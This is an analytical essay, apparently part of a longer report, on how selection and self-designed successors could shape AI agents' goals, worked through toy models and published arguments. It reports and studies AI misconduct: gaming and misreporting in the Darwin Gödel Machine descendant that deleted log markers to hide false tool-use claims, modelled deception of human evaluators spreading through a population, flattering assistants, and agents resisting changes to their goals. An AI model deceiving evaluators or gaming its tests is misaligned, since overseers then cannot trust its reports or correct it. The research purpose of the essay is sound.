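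Agents also have to recognise altruism itself, not just a sign of it. Biologists call a trait that makes its bearers recognise and help one another a greenbeard. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that greenbeards can make relatedness positive between individuals who aren't kin. But a mutant that shows the sign without helping others does better still. Agents can face the same problem even if they can read each other's weights, because they may not understand what they read. It is easiest to verify that another system is an exact copy, so recognition is likely to work first between copies, which already have a reason to help one another.

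Even if all the AI systems in a group help each other, they might do nothing for people. In the example, a group whose members help only each other grows 2.0-fold. If its members also give up 0.1 to help people and get nothing back, it grows 1.9-fold and is outcompeted by groups that don't. EJT's reply therefore gives a reason to expect AI systems to be good to one another, but it gives a reason to expect them to be good to people only if people add at least as much to the group's growth as helping them takes away. Hendrycks makes a similar point, and adds that selection between groups makes the competition between them harsher. For example, chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and attack other troops.

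How far cooperation extends depends partly on how the population is divided. In the simulations in *The evolution of universal cooperation*, cooperation crossed group boundaries more easily when groups were larger, and stayed more within groups when there were many small ones. The simulations only covered outsiders who could contribute to the common good, so they don't show what would happen to those who can't.

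### People as useful partners

Whether selection favours AI systems that treat people well depends largely on what people can offer them. People own the power stations, the chip factories and nearly all the data centres, and an AI system can legally use them only in exchange for money or work. While people own these, even a lineage of AI systems that is completely indifferent to people may spread further by serving them than by fighting them.

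Hendrycks expects cooperation between people and AI systems to end, because much more capable systems would benefit little from working with us. He compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer. In his lecture slides, he similarly says that trade with people will lose its value as AI advances.

An AI agent that is better than people at everything can still gain from trading with them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an agent can write 100 reports or inspect two machines using a rented robot, while a person can write one report or inspect one machine. The agent gives up 50 reports for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only one. Both therefore gain if the agent gives the person more than one report but fewer than 50 in exchange for an inspection.

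But comparative advantage assumes that people keep what they own. If the land and electricity that support one person for an hour could instead run another agent and its robot for an hour, a lineage that took them would get two inspections instead of the one it would get through trade. Trade would continue only if the lineage would lose more by taking these resources than it would gain from the extra inspection. People could ensure this if they were able to defend their property, or if they controlled something that AI systems couldn't replace or seize.

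Very unequal partners can stay together in nature. Hendrycks mentions that reef-building corals can receive up to 90 per cent of the organic material that the algae living inside them produce. The partnership lasts because the coral, though it makes little food itself, gives the algae shelter and the compounds they need.

People could benefit without offering anything in return, because a disposition that spreads for its usefulness among AI systems may also affect how they treat others, as people's habits of care sometimes extend to animals that can't return it. An AI system that was honest with every trading partner might be honest with people too, because it had never needed to tell them apart. But telling people from programs is usually easy, and if kindness to people reduces how many copies a system makes, a variant that is kind only to other AI systems will become more common relative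 to the rest. The broader kindness could last for a long time if such variants seldom arose or if kindness to people reduced copying very little.

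## Whether agents with other goals can copy themselves just as well

The map-cataloguing agents in the data centre, type A, lost share to type B because they used a tenth of their resources on maps in every generation. At that rate, their share falls from 90 per cent to about 1 per cent after 65 generations. An agent that wants as many maps catalogued as possible would do better to put all its resources into copying now and catalogue the maps later. Type A would then grow 2.0-fold per generation, as type B does, and keep its 90 per cent share for as long as it waited.

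Selection moves the average goal only if goals affect how many copies agents leave. When agents with different goals copy equally fast, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, apart from chance. An agent that wanted to write poems or make paperclips could follow the same copying plan. Selection might therefore have no effect on the final goals of far-sighted agents, the things they want for their own sake.

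Waiting also makes sense by type A's own standards. Suppose the hardware runs out after ten generations, and all the A agents then spend one full generation on maps. If they do no maps before then, the original 900 agents will have grown to 921,600. Had they spent a tenth on maps along the way, they would number only about 321,000. Including the earlier maps, their total output would match what about 361,000 agents catalogue in one generation. Waiting therefore gets roughly two and a half times as many maps catalogued.

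### The case for copying first

Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012 about two civilisations spreading through space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman thought the two would be almost evenly matched. Both would send out self-copying probes, and the Eudaimonians' probes would carry an extra instruction to start producing happy lives once there were no new galaxies left to reach. A probe already needs engines, a factory, star charts and an AI to run them, so one more instruction might slow it by a trillionth. After ten billion light years, that probe would then be a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the differences that chance collisions would cause.

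In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argued that agents have reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves whatever they want for the distant future, so evolution doesn't favour self-interest as such. Animals seldom plan backwards from a distant outcome, so they evolved drives that lead to offspring without any plan. If people build systems that do plan this way, Christiano expects selection not to favour any of their values over others.

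He later called a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, because an agent with good values can copy whatever strategy its rivals use. Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) illustrates it with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants only paperclips. The two behave identically until the end, when the utilitarian builds happy minds and the AI builds paperclips.

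### How small a cost still matters

Holding a goal in reserve always slows an agent's growth at least slightly. If it slows type A's growth by a fraction $c$ per generation, the ratio of A agents to B agents is multiplied by $(1-c)^n$ over $n$ generations. The ratio changes little until the number of generations approaches $1/c$.

| Type A grows more slowly by | A's share after 65 generations | After 650 generations |
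|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | effectively none |
| 1% | 82% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 82% |
| nothing | 90% | 90% |

Shulman's argument therefore requires that the competition be limited in length, as well as that the disadvantage be small. In an endless universe, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the outcome. But Shulman pointed out that the universe's expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so colonists can travel only a few billion light years.

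Storing a goal takes very little space. The files that make up a text-file agent's personality are about one twenty-millionth the size of a terabyte of weights. If that extra length slowed copying in proportion, type B would need about 44 million generations to catch up with type A.

Mistakes could slow type A down much more. A type A agent has to judge when to stop copying itself and turn to maps, a decision that a type B agent does not have to make. If one type A agent in a hundred stops too early in each generation, type A as a whole grows 1 per cent more slowly.

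Detection has the same effect. If rivals or people can identify the agents that are waiting to catalogue maps, and they delete 1 per cent of those agents each generation, the goal again puts type A at a 1 per cent disadvantage, even though type A behaves exactly like type B. Detection could also help type A, since neighbours might prefer to deal with agents that plan to stop multiplying one day. But when nobody can read an agent's goal, tests of its present behaviour won't separate the two types, so a harmful goal is as protected from selection as a harmless one.

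A lineage can also lose a goal while postponing it. If 1 per cent of type A's offspring forget about maps in each generation and become type B, A's share falls to 47 per cent after 65 generations. If 5 per cent do, it falls to 3 per cent. The loss is larger than in the table because each lost A agent becomes an extra B agent. Selection doesn't correct this transmission change, because a postponed goal doesn't affect copying. Type A could check that its successors still want maps, but the checks use resources too, and Carlsmith notes that agents who don't care what their successors value save those resources.

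### Bostrom and Hanson on costly values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was much more pessimistic in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which uploads, human minds running on computers, can copy themselves and compete for work. Much of what people value for its own sake, such as humour, games, art and conversation, takes time and energy. These activities may have helped our ancestors reproduce, for instance by showing off their health or intelligence, but they might not help uploads. Uploads that spend time and energy on them would then lose to uploads that only work and copy themselves. In another scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until nothing conscious is left. Bostrom thought that preventing such outcomes might require worldwide control over evolution.

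In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a similar process among digital minds and space colonists. Goals that no longer help in competition might disappear, just as whales lost their feet. Even if people later got the chance to stop the competition, their values might have changed by then.

Shulman and Christiano would reply that an upload that loves games can put off playing them. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. If parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the labour, the values are the parents', and the children are what the parents value. Bostrom's argument is strong when applied to labour, because a worker that stops to play is slower than one that doesn't. It is weaker when applied to values, because a population of joyless workers could be gathering resources for a joyful future. But the plan for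 that future has to be kept somewhere, and in Bostrom's scenario competition is redesigning every part of the workers, so it could remove any plan kept in them.

Robin Hanson expects competition to shape final goals themselves. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he starts from the claim that evolution selects creatures that behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. People do this through a mess of habits and desires that they poorly understand. With enough further evolution, he predicts, our descendants, including artificial ones, will know directly and abstractly that they simply value having more descendants. If a government decided which artificial descendants could reproduce, they would learn to please it, but only as a means of reproducing. Anyone who spends resources on other things, such as building a useful bridge, has to accept that people like them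 will make up a declining fraction of the future.

As long as waiting is its best plan, a patient type A agent behaves as if it wanted only descendants, which fits Hanson's starting claim. His further claim, that the wish for descendants will replace other final goals, requires agents that want only descendants to do better than patient ones. He argues that they will, because a simple, abstract goal makes it easier to work out what to do in varied surroundings. On this view, type A is at a disadvantage because it has to reason its way from wanting maps to copying itself. Nobody has measured that disadvantage. It could be tiny, because an agent can work out the answer once and store it as a rule to copy now and reconsider later.

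A risk of stored rules, however, is that descendants may keep the rule to copy but lose the reason for it, which would make them type B. Carlsmith thinks there is some pressure in this direction, since agents that value power and growth for their own sake may have an advantage over those that value them only as means.

Hanson later added that there may be many equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other values. He thought the conditions for such an equilibrium could be hard to maintain for long.

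### Whether the time to spend ever comes

Type A keeps its share while its agents wait, but no maps get catalogued during that time. If the data centre is full and the operator still deletes agents at random and replaces them with copies of the survivors, type A's share falls again as soon as its agents start cataloguing. If they use all their resources for cataloguing, they leave no copies.

The agents could keep waiting, but selection also acts on how long they wait. A lineage that plans to stop waiting after 100 generations will lose to one that plans to stop after 200, and both will lose to one that never stops. If the competition never ends, an agent that wants maps but never gets round to making them has the same effect on the world as one that never wanted them.

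Type A benefits from waiting only if there is a later time when it can use resources on its goal without losing what it has. In a data centre that is full and no longer deletes anything, each type's share stays fixed, so the A agents can work on maps undisturbed. Where rivals can attack, the A agents must be able to defend their servers with few resources. Assadi lists a strong advantage for defenders as one of three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future, along with a world government and strong coordination between separate powers.

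People can only guess whether defenders would have such an advantage in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance at perhaps 80 per cent, and so estimates that leaving locust-like agents unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare. If attackers had the advantage, other agents would need to keep building weapons for as long as the locust-like ones did.

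Locusts may also be willing to destroy resources that other agents want to use later. Suppose type B runs its servers so hard that they fail permanently soon afterwards, which lets it make 5 per cent more copies per generation. Type A refuses to do this because it wants working servers at the end. Type B then grows from a tenth of the population to half in about 45 generations. Type A could keep up by wrecking its own servers, but it would lose part of what it was saving for.

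Shulman's answer was that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as this gained them more than it used up. They would stop when few unclaimed places were left, which is also when extra speed is worth least to the Locusts. This answer holds if burning gives only a slight advantage. Carlsmith worries about cases where it gives a larger one, such as burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could agree not to do this, because both would rather keep the galaxy. A locust would have no reason to agree, because its only use for the galaxy is to burn it.

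### Goals that can't wait, and selection for patience

Some goals give an agent no reason to copy itself first. An agent that wants ten maps catalogued can catalogue them and stop, so it has no use for a million copies. An agent whose goal is to obey its owner won't copy itself if the owner forbids it. The argument applies only to goals that an agent could achieve better with more resources, and that allow it to do what is needed to get them.

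Some agents object to what competing requires. Carlsmith's examples include agents that refuse to lie or steal and agents that have to protect frail biological humans. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, which other agents would object to. Postponing their goals until after the race doesn't help these agents, because the harm happens during it. Buhler thinks the postponement argument works for some pairs of values but not for others, such as when colonists who value spreading compete with colonists who object to polluting space.

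A commenter on Buhler's post adds that the number of routes to success matters. Suppose a civilisation can reach the most advanced technology only by covering half its planets with computer chips. Civilisations that are unwilling to do this will lose to the rest. The commenter's more realistic version replaces the chips with computer programs that suffer. If there are several routes, agents can avoid the one they object to and still keep up, although a longer route again slows them down.

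Impatience also stops agents from postponing their goals. An agent whose resources double each generation will wait if it values a map catalogued next generation more than half as much as one catalogued now. If it has a one in ten chance of losing everything while it waits, the threshold rises to 56 per cent. Waiting takes far more patience late in a race, when hardware is nearly full and growth might slow to 1 per cent per generation. Only agents that value next generation's maps at 99 per cent or more of today's will then wait.

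For this reason, Christiano argues that selection favors patience. Patient investors reinvest their returns and end up owning much of the wealth, and parents who care a lot about the future may have more children to influence it. He expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be successors of people who care today about what happens then, and he expects preferences about one's own near future to gradually die out.

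Selection on patience can still change the mix of final goals. Suppose half the agents want maps and half want poems, and that 80 per cent of the map-lovers are patient but only 20 per cent of the poem-lovers are. Each generation, patient agents grow 2.0-fold and impatient ones 1.8-fold. After 65 generations nearly all the agents are patient, and 80 per cent of them want maps. Wanting maps didn't help agents copy themselves any more than wanting poems did, but it happened to be more common among patient agents. Goals about the present moment are incompatible with patience, so selection would remove them even among agents that reason perfectly.

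This led Christiano to expect altruism to have far more influence in the future than it has now. He thought that people's long-term preferences, unlike their short-term ones, look much like their stated moral views, though he admitted that his evidence came mostly from academics and intellectuals. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of his argument, concludes that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future, because too many unknown factors interact to produce it. Patience by itself gives little reassurance about AI, because Christiano claimed only that patient people tend to be altruistic. An AI could be extremely patient and want to turn the galaxy into paperclips over a billion years.

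Hanson also thinks selection favours agents that put more weight on the future, but he and Christiano disagree about what these patient agents will eventually want. Christiano's position is stronger if agents can preserve a goal through many generations with almost no competitive disadvantage and then safely spend their resources on it. Hanson's is stronger if competition continues indefinitely, or if each generation loses the goal slightly more often than it recovers it.

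### Human fertility

Humans can plan further ahead than other animals, so they offer a rough test of whether agents with other goals will first copy themselves to help achieve those goals. On the whole, people don't do this. Fertility has fallen sharply in rich countries, even though people there could afford to raise more children than almost any of their ancestors. People who care about music or political reform rarely have many children in order to produce more musicians or reformers.

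Bostrom (2009) attributes the decline to our species not being in evolutionary equilibrium. Our instincts about reproduction and raising children don't maximise fitness in present conditions, and evolution needs many generations to reshape them. Only about six generations have passed since fertility began to fall in much of Europe. Even if a wish for large families passed exactly from parent to child and gave an 11 per cent advantage, like type B's, six generations would raise its share only from 10 to about 17 per cent. Real inheritance is much less exact. The fertility decline therefore shows that goals other than reproduction can guide whole societies for a century or more, but not that they will last.

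It is also weak evidence against postponement, because people have little reason to follow type A's plan. Children are poor copies of their parents' goals, as Christiano notes, and a reformer's children may not care about reform. Parents also die before most of their descendants are born, and they want many things for themselves. An AI system that can copy its files exactly and has a goal reaching far into the future has none of these reasons to reject the plan.

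The human delay is also a poor guide to AI because AI generations can be much shorter. Six human generations take about 150 years, but agents that their owner replaces every week go through six in six weeks. If such agents devote resources to their goals as people do, selection against them could take effect before anyone had studied the trend.

A charitable foundation that reinvests its income for later use is a closer human parallel to type A than a family is. Christiano points out that a foundation can expand only by hiring new staff, who strongly influence what it does. Its values slowly move towards those of the people available to hire, even if its founders faithfully postponed their spending.

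## When AI systems design their own successors

An AI system that trains its successor or writes its successor's instructions has much more say over what that successor will want than the founders of a charitable foundation, who can't choose what future staff will value. The average goal of a population of AI systems can then change mainly because of how systems design their successors, and less because some systems leave more successors than others.

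In the data centre, selection raised type B's share by 0.99 percentage points in the first generation. Suppose type A agents design their successors instead of copying themselves, and 5 per cent of the designs leave out map cataloguing because the designer wanted a faster copier. In the Price equation, this change counts as transmission and adds about 4.5 points to B's share, more than four times as much as selection. Design can also work against selection. If every agent of both types gave its successors the map goal, type B would vanish in one generation even though it copies faster.

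Random mutation seldom moves an average this far, because mutations don't all push in the same direction. Successors may also inherit their parent's way of designing, so selection can favor lineages of good designers.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris built a mathematical model of evolution among AI systems that design their own successors. In standard biological models, mutations are roughly reversible, so a population can move back and forth among a fixed set of types. An AI system, by contrast, may design a successor that has little in common with itself, and it has an effectively infinite number of designs to choose from. The number of programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits. Nearly all would crash or run forever without producing anything, but Harris still expects that many could design successors.

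He therefore places programs on an infinite branching tree. Each program has one parent and can appear in only one generation, and no lineage ever returns to an earlier design. The chance that program $m$ proposes program $n$ as its successor, if it proposes any, is $Q_{nm}$. The fitness of program $m$, written $f_m$, is the amount of computing resources that people give to its descendants. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount that program $m$ has in generation $t$, the next generation is

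$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t).$$

People control fitness $f$ but not $Q$, so they can refuse to run the successors a program proposes but can't decide which ones it proposes. They might base $f$ on a program's results on a computing task, or on their own judgement after talking to the program or testing its descendants.

In this model, fitness can fall forever. Suppose every program proposes exactly one successor, so the tree is a single path, and each successor has half its parent's fitness. Selection can't stop the decline because each generation contains only one kind of program. All the change is transmission change, and Fisher's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes exact copying. Harris admits it seems odd for an AI to keep designing worse successors, but notes that a temporary fall in fitness could be a necessary step towards a better design. An AI might also misjudge what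 people will want to run.

### Good designers and good performers

Because a program's fitness may differ greatly from that of its descendants, Harris measures long-term success with what he calls the lineage exponent:

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the amount of resources program $n$'s lineage holds after $s$ generations if the program started with one unit. The exponent is the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the long run. For example, a lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2.

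Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5, while program Y has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, X's lineage is three times as large as Y's. After five generations Y's is slightly larger, and after twenty it is almost eighty times as large. Any goal that comes with Y's skill at designing successors will spread with it, even if the goal didn't improve Y's own performance.

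In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a similar mismatch in coding agents that edit their own code, whose scores on software engineering tests can differ from their potential for self-improvement. Developers of earlier systems used these scores to choose which agents to modify further, assuming that high scorers would also have promising descendants. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure inspired by the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor with all its descendants.

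A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. Harris gives an example in which the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program is equally likely to propose a fitter or a less fit successor. The first step changes fitness by a half, the second by a quarter, and so on, which keeps fitness between 0 and 2. The first program's exponent is 2, but if its immediate successor is less fit, that successor's exponent is only 1. The lineage of any program with even one downward step in its history eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

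The exponent describes a lineage's growth over the very long run, and the lineage may die out before then. If people looked at X and Y after one generation and stopped funding Y, its better descendants would never exist. A lineage may also have no exponent, because its average growth may keep rising and falling over ever longer periods. One lineage can then repeatedly come to make up nearly the whole population and lose that share each time.

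### Why locked copies make fitness rise

Harris looked for conditions under which mean fitness must approach the highest level that programs can reach. One such condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. A company could do something similar by reserving 5 per cent of every program's successors for locked copies.

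Suppose η is 5 per cent, and programs can come arbitrarily close to a fitness of 2.0 but can't exceed it. Eventually a program with a fitness of 1.98 appears, and its locked copies multiply 1.98-fold in every later generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.95 or less multiply at most 1.95-fold. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness can multiply up to 2.0-fold, but at least 5 per cent of their successors are locked copies with the same fitness, which leaves an average of at most 1.9 other successors per program. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.95 therefore take over the population. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.0, so mean fitness approaches 2.0.

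This can take a long time. If the locked copies start as one millionth of the population and the rest multiplies 1.95-fold each generation, the locked copies need about 900 generations to reach half.

Harris shows that mean fitness can keep rising and falling forever even if a fixed share of each program's successors is at least as fit as their parent. This is because later descendants may lose the fitness that earlier ones preserved, unless they are locked copies.

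The result also depends on fitness having an upper limit. Without one, a new program may be so fit that its successors outnumber all the locked copies that earlier programs left. If 5 per cent of those successors are locked, 1 per cent are even fitter and the rest can't reproduce, nearly 94 per cent of the population has a fitness of zero. This can happen again in the next generation, even while mean fitness keeps reaching higher levels.

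When fitness has a limit, almost the whole population ends up locked. In Harris's model, a tiny remaining share of designers can still produce better programs, because he treats computing resources as infinitely divisible. In a data centre with room for 1,000 agents, chance could remove the last designer. The population would then stop improving before it reached maximum fitness, much as some of Hintze's populations did once they stopped mutating.

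### Benefit to people, and deception

Harris assumes that each program contributes separately to human benefit, and that programs with a given fitness have some average benefit. If this average is bounded and changes continuously with fitness, η-locking with bounded fitness makes the expected benefit approach the average at maximum fitness. That average may be low, for example if people give the most resources to the most flattering assistants and those assistants provide little benefit.

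A population can be dangerous even when almost all its programs are useful. Suppose an ordinary program does one unit of good, but one in a million does ten million units of harm. The average is then about nine units of net harm per program. Harris shows that if there is no limit to the harm a program can do, expected benefit does not necessarily recover even as fitness approaches its maximum.

In his model of deception, a program's fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from its real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. Programs inherit capability and deception independently, so deceptive programs are no better or worse than honest ones at designing capable successors. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, both contributions rise to their reachable maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.5, fitness reaches its maximum of 2.0 only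 when both are at their highest.

A fully capable but honest program in this example has a fitness of 1.5, so its fully deceptive counterpart multiplies a third faster. If the deceptive type started as one program in a million, it would become as common as the honest type in about 48 generations. Eicher's simulations also showed harmful traits spreading because they looked good on a test, but Harris proves that deception reaches its maximum in his model even when people also reward capability.

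The proof applies only if deception increases fitness and some lineage can produce deceptive programs. If people always caught deceptive programs and refused to run their successors, deception would reduce fitness. If no program designed a deceptive successor, selection could not spread deception. Capability and deception may also not be independent, since a more capable program might be better at deceiving people or might gain less from it.

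Harris tentatively suggests giving out computing resources according to objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, although programs could still score well on a test without doing what its designers wanted.

He describes the model as extremely simplified. The programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to rival lineages. They also can't change how they design successors when people's behaviour changes, so if evaluators begin to punish flattery, a program can't respond by designing a less flattering successor. The tree rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of older ones, though developers routinely do both. The results show what can happen when deliberate design replaces random mutation, but they don't predict how quickly a real population would change or which goals it would end up with.

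### Three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao, in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study how quickly a population adjusts when its environment changes. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and only one succeeds in each generation. For example, AI agents might put copies of themselves on two kinds of server. In each generation, one kind or the other fails, destroying all the copies on it. If the first kind survives in 60 per cent of generations, a lineage grows fastest in the long run by putting 60 per cent of its copies there. A lineage that put all its copies on the more reliable kind would die out the first time that kind failed.

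If the first kind survives with probability $p$ and a lineage puts a share $f$ of its copies there, the growth it loses compared with the best choice is

$$R_p(f)=p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

In Lo and Zhao's main example, the probability of success changes from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 already follows the new best behaviour, and the others still follow the old one. Their loss is about 0.081 per generation, so they grow roughly 8 per cent more slowly.

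Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only as the better lineage becomes more common. Under Lamarckian evolution, the worse lineage also learns. It closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passes the improvement on, so it moves from 40 to 42 per cent, then to 43.8. Under agent-directed evolution, the worse lineage first generates one or more variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in Lamarckian evolution.

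| How the population adapts | Generations until the loss falls to 1% of its initial value |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow here mainly because the better lineage starts out rare. Making it ten times rarer would add about 28 generations, and if it were absent at the start, the population could never adapt, because the model has no mutation. Learning, by contrast, doesn't require any individual to start with the right behaviour.

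In this example, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. If it closes only 1 per cent, Lamarckian adaptation takes 223 generations, longer than Darwinian adaptation. Searching among variants always speeds up learning in the model, although each extra variant helps less than the one before. If a variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, using five variants minimizes the total resources needed in the main example, and a system that learned faster would need fewer variants.

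The comparison also shows how learning can protect goals from selection. Under Darwinian evolution, the better lineage takes over, and any goal it carries becomes common too. When the other lineage learns, the difference in growth soon disappears, so the better lineage typically rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. The population learns to use its servers well while its mix of goals hardly changes.

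### Reaching the wrong target sooner

These results assume that the evaluator recognises the best behaviour. If the evaluator has a different target, search and learning move the lineage towards that target just as quickly, and adding more variants speeds this up without correcting the target.

Suppose the best share is still 60 per cent, but the evaluator favours 70. A lineage that starts at 40 per cent improves until it reaches 60, then gets worse while its evaluations keep improving. It passes 60 per cent after about 11 generations with learning alone, but after about three with one variant per generation, which gives people much less time to notice that better evaluations no longer mean better performance.

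Selection can eventually correct the mistake if another lineage still has the best behaviour and reproduction depends on actual results. In this example, such a lineage would need roughly 400 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Smaller evaluator errors take longer to correct because the better lineage has less of an advantage.

Such a correction would not always help people. In Lo and Zhao's model, the behaviour that developers intend also reproduces fastest. If developers wanted their agents to use fewer servers than would be best for copying, selection would push the agents away from that goal.

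In a real case, the Darwin Gödel Machine's search exploited its evaluator. The test used markers in an agent's log to detect false claims of tool use. According to Lo and Zhao, one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. Because this test was automated, the case also shows that Harris's suggestion would not stop systems from gaming their evaluations.

Lo and Zhao keep the effectiveness of learning and search constant, but a system that redesigns itself might also get better at redesigning. It could then approach its target faster and faster, whether or not the target was right.

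### Why agents might protect their goals

An agent that can choose its successor's goal will usually have a reason to pass on its own. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, illustrates the reasoning with an agent that loves books. If someone changed its goal to burning books, its future actions would destroy what it now cares about. The agent judges the change by its present goal, so it should try to prevent it. Likewise, a type A agent that wants maps catalogued has no reason to build a successor that copies itself faster but will never catalogue any.

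Omohundro expects such agents to study themselves carefully before making changes, and to state their goals explicitly so that later versions will keep them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he calls tendencies like these "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

He gives three exceptions. One is an agent whose goal is about its own stored goal. For example, if it wants that stored goal to have the value zero for as long as possible, it could achieve this by changing what it has stored. Another is an agent whose goal takes up a lot of memory, which might delete parts that it never expects to use.

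The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, matters more in a competitive population. An agent may deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting others see it. Without that desire, the agent would have no reason to carry out its threats, so an attacker could dismiss them. If many agents deliberately changed their goals this way, desires for revenge could become common, and successors might inherit them long after the original danger had passed.

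*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current goal. An agent that doesn't foresee the effects may change its goal by accident. One that judges the future by whatever goal it will have at that point may choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. For example, an agent meant to catalogue maps could change its goal to having an empty catalogue, and then judge that it had fully succeeded.

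Omohundro describes a related problem with a chess robot that keeps a count of the games it has won. If its goal is to make the count as high as possible, it can increase the number without playing, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games.

Omohundro argues that sufficiently powerful systems will come to behave as if they were maximising a single measure of value, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles without being better off. Capable agents therefore have a reason to remove such inconsistencies, but the argument doesn't show that today's language models already have stable goals to protect.

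Even an agent that wants to preserve its goal may describe it wrongly to its successor. Training leaves goals spread across billions of weights, so the agent may omit part of its goal or exaggerate another part. In the persona experiment, for instance, the offspring rated the character higher than its parent had. If such errors tend to go in one direction, the average goal can shift even though every agent is trying to keep its own.

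### Trusting a successor that is just as strong

A designer may also be unable to prove that its successor will act well. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goals, and those agents then approve others like themselves. They called this tiling because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

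Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. If the agent had to check all the successor's actions in advance, the successor would be of little use. The agent instead has to prove in general that any action the successor proves to be good really is good. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent has to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

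A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets in the way. Let $T$ be the agent's system of proof, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $T$ can prove the statement $\varphi$. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

Suppose the agent could prove that if it has a proof of the statement "deleting every map is good", then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that deleting every map is good. An agent that proved its own reasoning trustworthy for all such statements could therefore prove that every action was good, which would make its proofs useless for choosing between actions.

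The agent can avoid this by building a successor that uses a weaker proof system, which the agent can prove reliable using its own stronger one. But that successor would need to build a still weaker one, so the lineage would lose reasoning power with each generation. The difficulty arises only when the successor reasons at least as well as its designer, as a lineage of self-improving systems requires.

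The problem may matter less outside formal logic. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that choose the option with the best expected outcome. Present-day AI systems don't require proofs before acting either, and can instead test a successor and accept some risk that it has a different goal.

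This risk adds up over generations, as it did when some of type A's offspring forgot about maps. Careful agents could avoid it by making only exact copies, but they would give up the benefits of redesign. Suppose all the agents in the data centre want maps, and 90 per cent of them are careful and multiply 1.8-fold per generation. The other 10 per cent redesign their successors and multiply 2.0-fold, but 1 per cent of their successors lose the map goal in each generation. After 65 generations, the redesigning lineage makes up 99 per cent of the population, and only a little over half of all agents still want maps. Selection favoured the agents that took more risks with their goal, even though every agent may have wanted to preserve it.

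### Fixed goals within lineages, selection between them

If agents solved all these problems and passed on their goals perfectly, the transmission change would be zero. The mix of goals within each lineage would stay the same as long as the goals did not affect copying, but selection between lineages would continue.

For example, three developers might each release a system that always preserves its goal. The first system starts with 60 per cent of the population and multiplies 1.8-fold per generation, the second starts with 30 per cent and multiplies 1.9-fold, and the third starts with 10 per cent and multiplies 2.0-fold. After 65 generations, the first has less than 1 per cent of the population, the second about 10 per cent and the third about 90 per cent. The most common goal has changed, although no system gave its successor a different one. In Lo and Zhao's Darwinian case, a lineage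 with fixed behaviour likewise grows from one in 10,000 to nearly the whole population.

Perfect preservation can even strengthen selection, because it would remove the reversion that held type B's share at 80 per cent.

Agents can protect a goal while redesigning how they pursue it, which may slow or stop selection. Suppose type A agents keep wanting maps but learn to copy themselves more efficiently, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in growth rates each generation. Type B's share then rises for a while and levels off at about 24 per cent, instead of passing 99 per cent.

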